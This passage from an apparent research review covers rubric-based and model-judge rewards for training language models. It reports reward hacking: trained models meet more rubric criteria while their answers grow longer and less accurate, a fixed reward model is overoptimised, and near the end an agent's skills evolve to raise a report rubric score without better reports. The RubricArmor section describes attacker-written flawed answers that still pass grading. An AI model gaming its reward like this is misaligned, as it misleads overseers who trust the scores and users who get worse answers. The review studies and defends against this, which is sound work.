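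In all four runs, this measure's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. It peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score was not useful for deciding when to stop. But both the measure and the panel's score depend on the rubric, so neither can be used to detect a criterion missing from it.

#### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

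To study missing criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with its untrained version. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them.

| Quality, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
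| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. These criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the model met more of the first kind (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but fewer of the second (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Its answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims.

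A rubric can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every false or irrelevant statement a model might add. Expert rubrics have the same problem to a lesser degree. In HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight goes to criteria that reward the presence of something, and 22.5% goes to criteria that penalise or check for faults. This imbalance may be why the model's HealthBench score kept improving even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained version.

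The researchers ran training only once in each setting and did not test whether a different mix of criteria would prevent the decline. The judges without rubrics were models, not physicians, and their preference may partly reflect a bias against long answers.

### Repairing rubrics before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find missing and vague rubric criteria before a model can exploit them. In one of their examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks.

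Their method, RubricArmor, repeats the following steps for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no accepted change:

1. An attacker writes an answer with a deliberate defect that should still earn full marks.
2. The usual judge applies the rubric. If the answer gets full marks, a separate quality judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair agent revises the rubric.
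4. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer now loses at least one mark and a reviewing agent finds the criteria sound.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which the better one was already known, so choosing at random would be right half the time.

| How the rubric was made | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the request | 70.1% |
| Best earlier method without a trained rubric writer | 74.0% |
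| Attacker only describes possible defects | 71.7% |
| Attacker writes a passing answer without a deliberate defect | 72.8% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Writing a bad answer and confirming its defect helped more than asking a model to criticise the rubric. The rubrics hardly grew (from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 with one model and test set), so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

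Which model writes the rubrics can matter more than whether they are repaired. On JudgeBench, one of the test sets, repairs raised the accuracy of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's rubrics from 62.1% to 73.6%. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's rubrics reached 83.5% without repairs and 87.5% with them.

Yang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three small models, with GPT-4.1 judging the results. RubricArmor did best on 13 of 15 measures. On a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that adjusts for answer length, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, while rubrics written directly raised it to 18.2%. The stronger Qwen3-4B improved from 40.0% to 42.4% with RubricArmor and to 41.7% with rubrics written directly.

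These results suggest that better rubrics lead to better training, but they don't measure how often the trained models exploited the rubrics. The repair step also tests the rubric on a known bad answer but not on a known good one, a weakness that VerifierBench found in agents' self-tests. A new criterion could therefore reject valid answers, and the reviewing agent could catch this only by reading the rubric. Yang and colleagues also warn that the quality judge's mistakes can carry over into the rubric.

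*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) used a simpler test for such gaps. The researchers planted seven faults, one at a time, in a high-scoring data science project and had several models grade each copy. Only one fault, the use of simulated data, substantially changed the score. The other six had little effect, either because the rubric did not cover them or because the graders missed them.

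### Training a rubric writer on its own answers

RubricArmor relies on a quality judge to identify bad answers. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, avoid this by assuming that a model's later answers are better than its earlier ones. One model, Qwen3-8B, writes both the answers and the rubrics, and a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, acts as judge and never changes. Training alternates between two phases of 50 steps:

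1. The model writes a rubric and eight answers for each request. The judge scores the answers with the rubric, and the model learns to write answers that score higher.
2. The model writes several rubrics for a request. The judge uses each one to score a current answer and an answer from 20 to 100 steps earlier. A rubric earns more reward the further it puts the current answer ahead, plus a smaller reward for a valid format.

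The model trained with EvoLM averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks. Training with rubrics from the original Qwen3-8B, which had no rubric training, gave 67.5%, or 1.8 points less, and GPT-4.1's rubrics gave 66.7%. Adding two other kinds of answer pair lowered EvoLM's average to 67.8%, so differences of this size may depend on details of the set-up or on chance.

The trained rubrics make judging easier by including the expected answer. For a question about the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the original model wrote five general criteria, such as using a correct method. The trained model put 80% of the weight on whether the answer was 144, so the small judge mainly had to look for that number. The instructions for writing rubrics also recommended such a criterion for questions with short answers, so training was not the only cause.

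If one model writes both the answer and the rubric and gets the same wrong number in each, the wrong answer gets a high score. Li and colleagues found a possible sign of this bias. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rubrics ranked answers correctly in 48.4% of cases when separate models filled the two roles and 46.0% when one model filled both. But the benchmark average after training was 69.3% with either setup.

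A judge's accuracy on fixed answers was generally a poor predictor of its usefulness in training. Skywork, a reward model that gives a score without a rubric, reached 86.4% on RewardBench 2, compared with 46.0% for EvoLM, but training with Skywork's scores gave a benchmark average of only 59.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation, in which the model being trained learned to raise a fixed reward without improving its answers.

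#### Comparison with expert rubrics

Li and colleagues also compared model-written and expert-written rubrics on the same answers. Two versions of a research assistant answered questions from HealthBench and from ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers using the expert rubrics, and Qwen3-1.7B ranked them using the model-written ones. The table shows how often the two rankings agreed on which of two answers was better.

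| Rubric writer | HealthBench | ResearchQA | ResearchQA, near-ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | 58.4% | 59.3% | 68.7% |
| Original Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 57.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 51.0% | 65.3% |

EvoLM's rubrics agreed best with the experts', but 58% is not far above the 50% expected by chance. It's unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the rubrics, because a weak judge, Qwen3-1.7B, applied the model-written rubrics and a strong judge applied the expert ones. Having Qwen3-1.7B apply both would help separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the judge. GPT-4.1's rubrics may have done poorly only because their criteria were too hard for such a small judge to apply.

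### When the "better" answer is not better

EvoLM's training depends on later answers being better than earlier ones, which Li and colleagues infer from the model's overall improvement. But in Mahmoud and colleagues' run with GPT-4o-mini, medical answers got worse after step 200 while the training score kept rising. If the same happened in EvoLM, its pairs would train the rubric writer to favor worse answers.

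Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, tested a similar assumption directly. Their system has a challenger that invents difficult tasks, a solver that answers them and a judge that scores the answers. The judge is a reward model rather than a rubric writer. The system trains it on two kinds of pair:

- The solver's answer should beat the challenger's, because only the solver practises answering.
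- An answer that combines the solver's answers to smaller subtasks should beat the solver's direct answer to the whole task.

Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair, in both orders and with ties left out.

| Answer assumed to be better | Preferred in the first round | Preferred later |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's over challenger's | 87.9% | about 66% |
| Combined over direct | 21.1% | above 50% from the fourth round, then about 70% to 80% |

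In the first round, the assumed order of the combined and direct answers was therefore wrong in almost four out of five cases. If the system used equal numbers of both kinds of pair, only about 55% of its labels were right, and about 87% of the wrong ones favoured a combined answer. As in Wilson and colleagues' experiments, such one-sided errors could add up during training and teach the judge to prefer the form of a combined answer whatever its quality.

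The early errors did little visible harm. A version with a fixed judge performed about as well as the full system for the first three rounds, when most of the combined answers were worse. Training the judge began to help later, when Opus's ratings favored the assumed winner in most pairs of both kinds. Chu and colleagues did not test a version with deliberately reversed pairs, which would show how many wrong labels the system can tolerate. Opus may also be biased toward long, structured answers.

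| Qwen3-4B | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Judge trained without combined answers | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| Judge trained without the challenger's answers | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| Full J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Training with the fixed judge, Skywork, accounts for 82% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. Skywork's developers had already trained it on preference data, so J-Zero depends on those earlier labels even though it uses no new ones. Chu and colleagues also stopped training when the benchmark scores began to fall, so the choice of final model depended partly on those scores.

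### Metrics that start from ten reference items

A few trusted examples can guard against wrong assumptions. ZeroCoder used ten labelled programming problems to recalibrate its selection rule. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used ten reference items to build a metric for agents that write and revise their own skills.

The metric combines small detectors that each detect one kind of fault. The system searches for combinations that agree with the ten items, and also guides the search by agreement about unlabelled outputs. The result is checked against a separate reference set that is not used in the search. The agent then uses the metric to improve its skills, while the metric continues to change.

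Zhang and colleagues tested the skill-writing system on Python problems, database queries and written reports. With the evolved metric as a guide, the system achieved 88% to 110% of the improvement it made when guided by the correct answers or the best available rubric. Results above 100% may be due to flaws in that rubric or chance variation in scores, and don't show that the metric was more accurate than the correct answers.

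The reference items seem essential. Without the safeguards based on them, the metric became a detector that could no longer distinguish good work from bad. This is probably because a detector that never finds a fault is always consistent, so checking for agreement on unlabelled outputs can't reveal the problem. Removing the system's procedure for adding and retiring detectors did not cause this failure.

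The safeguards did not prevent all exploitation. On the report-writing task, the agent's skills evolved to raise the rubric score without improving the reports. An independent judge exposed the problem, and adding one detector fixed it. Another judge, which was given the task, then preferred the new reports to the pre-evolution reports in 77% of pairs, excluding ties.
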